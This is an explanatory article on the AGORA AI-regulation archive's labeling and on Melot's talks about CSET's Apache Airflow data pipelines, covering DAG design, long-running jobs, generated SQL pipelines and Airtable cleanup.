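AGORA collects laws, regulations and standards that deal directly with AI. A trained reader decides which of 77 labels apply to each document, and a second reader reviews the result. The labels cover the risks and harms the document addresses, the methods it uses, the incentives to comply, and the industries affected. The archive leaves out general laws that also affect AI, such as the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, because including them would leave no clear limit on what to collect. A newer regulation that applies that act to AI would qualify.

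To test the labels, Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two separate pairs of readers. The pairs' agreement, adjusted for chance, averaged .83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it was only .43 for the worst label, so a high average can include labels that aren't reliable enough to count. Coverage was narrow at first. In July 2024, 140 of the 168 finished documents were US federal laws or regulations, or parts of them. The archive has since grown to more than 1,000 documents, and teams from MIT and Carnegie Mellon University have joined the work.

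The paper doesn't list each author's contribution. In its *Documentation* for the AGORA dataset, ETO credits Arnold, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff with the labels and the instructions for using them, and doesn't name Melot. Judging by her job, she probably worked on the software, but this is a guess. Arnold and colleagues cite the 2020 brief by Murdick, Dunham and Melot when they argue that people need standard concepts before they can compare regulations.

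## Public talks on building CSET's data systems

Melot gave a talk about CSET's data pipelines on September 10, 2024, according to Airflow Summit's archive. She discussed them again in February 2025 in an 18-minute episode of The Data Flowcast. Her slides for the talk are the more detailed source. The podcast's show notes list eight takeaways, but the producers wrote them, so they are better evidence of what she discussed than of her opinions.

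### How Airflow works

Airflow suits work that has a clear start and end and repeats on a schedule. In Apache Airflow's *What is Airflow®?*, the software's developers describe a DAG, Airflow's term for one pipeline, as a schedule, a set of tasks and the order in which the tasks depend on each other. A weekly DAG for research papers might have four tasks:

fetch papers → link records → classify articles → publish table

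Each arrow means that a task waits for the one before it. With Airflow, linking starts when fetching has succeeded, however long that takes. If an engineer instead scheduled fetching for midnight and linking for 3 a.m., linking would start on incomplete data whenever fetching took four hours.

If classification fails, Airflow doesn't publish the new table, so readers still have last week's complete version. An engineer can find the error in Airflow's web interface, fix it and rerun the failed task without fetching all the papers again.

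DAG stands for directed acyclic graph. "Directed" means that the connections between tasks have a direction, and "acyclic" means that they never form a loop. If fetching also had to wait for publishing, no task could start. It's a graph rather than a list because a task can wait for several others. For example, linking might wait for two fetching tasks, one for arXiv and one for OpenAlex, that run at the same time.

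### CSET's setup

CSET had used Airflow since 2020 and had 93 DAGs by the time of the talk, according to Melot's slides. The DAGs ran on Cloud Composer, Google's hosted version of Airflow. CSET's real process for scholarly literature has more steps than the example above and uses several DAGs.

Airflow mostly coordinates this work while other services do the heavy computing. It sends large queries to BigQuery, Google's database service for very big tables, and uses BigQuery to check the results. Dataflow, another Google service, runs the classifiers and some of the data cleaning. This division suits tables as large as CSET's. For the public web tools, pipelines copy data from BigQuery to Cloud SQL, a service for conventional databases, which generally handle small lookups faster.

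Melot's slides also break down the data team, which was part of an organization of more than 60 people:

| Staff | Number | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Data research analysts | 3 | Helping research analysts who don't write code |
| Data scientists and an NLP engineer | 4 | Maintaining and adding to particular datasets |
| Software engineer and Technical Lead | 2 | Pipelines and web applications |
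| Translation lead, ETO analytic lead, survey specialist, director and deputy director of data science | 5 | Their own specialties |

Ninety-three DAGs isn't many by industry standards. At the same conference, the grocery delivery company Instacart described running more than 2,000. But if CSET's two engineers had looked after every DAG themselves, each would have had about 46, which is probably why much of the talk was about letting other people create pipelines.

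### Jobs that run for days

Tasks such as linking and clustering take a long time and need a lot of memory, so CSET ran some of them on large rented machines. Airflow started these tasks over SSH, a secure remote connection, and kept the connection open while they ran. Melot reported that the tasks sometimes failed after several days.

The likely cause is the connection itself. Over several days, even a brief network fault can break it, and Airflow may then mark the task as failed although the job was going well. CSET's engineers therefore changed the procedure:

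1. Airflow starts the job in the background on the remote machine, so the job no longer needs an open connection.
2. When the job is done, the machine uploads an empty file to an agreed place in Google's cloud storage.
3. A sensor, which is an Airflow task that waits for some condition, looks for the file and lets the DAG continue once it appears.

The file can be empty because only its existence matters. Melot called the method "clunky" and said that engineers have to log in to the remote machine to read the job's logs, which Airflow would normally show in its web interface.

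The method has other weaknesses that aren't on Melot's slides. A job that crashes leaves no file, so the sensor can't distinguish it from a slow job, and the DAG may wait a long time for nothing. An old file could also let the DAG continue too early. Engineers can prevent both problems with a little more code, for instance by giving the file a new name for each run, and CSET may well have done so. The method still seems worthwhile for a small team, since having to read logs in another place is a much smaller problem than losing days of computing.

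### Pipelines made from SQL queries

Airflow's users normally define DAGs in Python, and the tool may not suit people who prefer clicking to coding, according to Apache Airflow. Melot reported that many of her colleagues on the data team were keen to learn Airflow, but not all of them focused on building pipelines. They often had a fairly simple task, which was to run a series of queries in SQL, the standard language for databases, then update the documentation and back up the tables.

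CSET's engineers wrote a program that generates such DAGs. A colleague supplies the queries, along with a list of their order and where the results should go, checks on the data, and a description of each column. For each list it finds, the program creates a DAG that runs the queries one after another and writes the results to a staging area. The DAG then runs the checks and copies the tables to the production area, where analysts use them.

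Suppose a data scientist wants a weekly table of AI papers by company. One query selects the AI papers and another counts them for each company. A check might require the new table to have at least 90 percent as many rows as the old one. If a supplier then sends an update that is missing most authors' employers, the new table fails the check in the staging area, and analysts keep using last week's table.

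With the generator, colleagues don't need to know Airflow, and engineers don't have to write nearly the same code for each new pipeline. Melot says the drawback is that there are several parts to set up, which some colleagues found "a bit overwhelming/confusing". Instead of Airflow, they have to learn CSET's own conventions, which no outside course teaches.

CSET also generated DAGs for other repetitive work. Each table from a supplier could have its own DAG, with its own schedule and settings. Each of the team's web scrapers used one script to fetch pages and another to extract the data, so an engineer could add a scraper by writing those two scripts and a settings file.

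According to Apache Airflow's documentation, generating many DAGs from a single file can also delay the start of tasks, because Airflow reads the file again just before each one runs. This probably mattered little at CSET, where the delay would be short compared with jobs that take hours.

Airflow's built-in dynamic task mapping is a possible alternative to generating whole DAGs, as CSET did. It lets one DAG decide, while it runs, how many copies of a task it needs. Astronomer, a company that sells Airflow services and wrote a guide linked in Melot's slides, now advises readers to consider this feature first. It works well for processing 20 similar files at once, but it's a poor substitute when each table needs its own schedule, which was one of CSET's reasons for generating DAGs.

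The podcast also covered dynamic DAG generation. Its notes list that topic at 7:20 and the next takeaway at 12:13, so it may have taken up more than a quarter of the episode. The next takeaway is that task mapping and DAG Factory can make workflows more efficient. DAG Factory is an open-source tool that, like CSET's generator, builds DAGs from settings files. Astronomer manages DAG Factory and publishes the podcast on its website, so it has a stake in the recommendation. The notes don't indicate that CSET had adopted either task mapping or DAG Factory.

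Like CSET, other organizations wanted colleagues to be able to build pipelines without learning Airflow. At the 2024 conference, a speaker from NCR Voyix, a retail technology company, described this need on a small team with twice as many data scientists as engineers. Wix, which makes software for building websites, presented a tool for business analysts that ran 8,000 workflows.

### Records that people clean by hand

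Some of CSET's data needs human judgment. Melot gave the example of organization names, which suppliers write in different ways, such as "International Business Machines Corporation" and "IBM (United States)". Suppose 700 AI papers have the long name and another 500 have the short one. A ranking would then show IBM as two moderately active companies, when its true total of 1,200 papers might put it near the top.

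CSET's analysts corrected such names in Airtable, an online database that looks like a spreadsheet. The team added the "worst offenders", chosen by number of papers or similar measures. An analyst cleaned each record and ticked a "reviewed" box. Once a week, a pipeline collected the reviewed records and updated a BigQuery table that other pipelines could use, including the one that merges article details.

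The tick box lets analysts work at their own pace, because the pipeline doesn't use a record until somebody marks it as done. Starting with the organizations that have the most papers makes the best use of limited time. But it leaves the names of small organizations uncorrected, so paper counts may be fairly reliable for big companies but not for start-ups. Melot presented the manual work as a stopgap. CSET was also working on a model to match names and on using the Research Organization Registry, a public list that gives each organization a permanent identifier.

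The code for these pipelines is public. According to CSET's *Airtable ETL*, a user writes a short settings file that names the Airtable table and the schedule, plus a query that combines the new records with the existing BigQuery table. The program then generates the DAG. It can also send records from BigQuery to Airtable for people to review. According to the instructions, the access key belongs to one person's Airtable account, so deleting that account would stop the pipelines until somebody replaced the key.

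### Melot's lessons

Melot ended the talk with lessons about engineering practice from building these systems. They are the clearest views she has stated in public.

Several problems come from the growth of data engineering at CSET, which began as one person's job. A team, unlike an engineer working alone, has to decide who fixes a broken pipeline. Melot gave the example of a supplier that changes the structure of its data. If the supplier renames a column from "year" to "publication_year", every query that uses the old name will fail, and each engineer may assume that another is dealing with it.

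She also considered it important for the rest of the data team to see when tasks fail and which tables come from which others (the data's lineage). Without seeing failures, a data scientist who finds the same number of AI papers as last week can't tell whether a supplier sent nothing new or the classifier failed. Lineage then helps them work out which other tables are out of date.

Airflow displays the order of tasks within a DAG, but CSET's literature data passes through several DAGs. According to the Data Flowcast's notes, lineage helps teams understand dependencies across DAGs. The notes also list OpenLineage, an open standard for recording lineage. "More data lineage" was the second most popular request in a 2023 survey of Airflow users, according to the summary of another talk at the 2024 conference.

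Melot called generated DAGs "a big help" because they let colleagues create pipelines without learning Airflow and keep the code DRY ("don't repeat yourself", a programmers' rule against having the same code in several places). If 20 pipelines each have their own copy of the backup step, an engineer has to correct any mistake in it 20 times. With a generator, one correction is enough, but one bad change to the generator can break all 20 pipelines.

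### The talk as evidence

Melot is a good source for how these systems worked because she managed the engineers who ran them and built pipelines herself. She also volunteered drawbacks, which suggests she wasn't only advertising the team's work. Public sources support parts of her account. The Airtable code works as she described, and CSET's own description of its data team lists the same kinds of specialists.

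Her account is weaker evidence of how much the changes helped. The slides contain no failure rates from before and after the switch to background jobs, no estimate of the hours saved, and no count of how many of the 93 DAGs came from a generator. Melot also headed the team that provided the SQL setup, and the colleagues who found it confusing might have been less enthusiastic about it than she was.

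Melot wrote "we" almost throughout, as speakers usually do when presenting a team's work, so it's unclear from the talk who designed or wrote each part. ETO credits her with orchestrating the scholarly literature pipelines, but her share of the work on the SQL generator and the Airtable pipelines is unknown.
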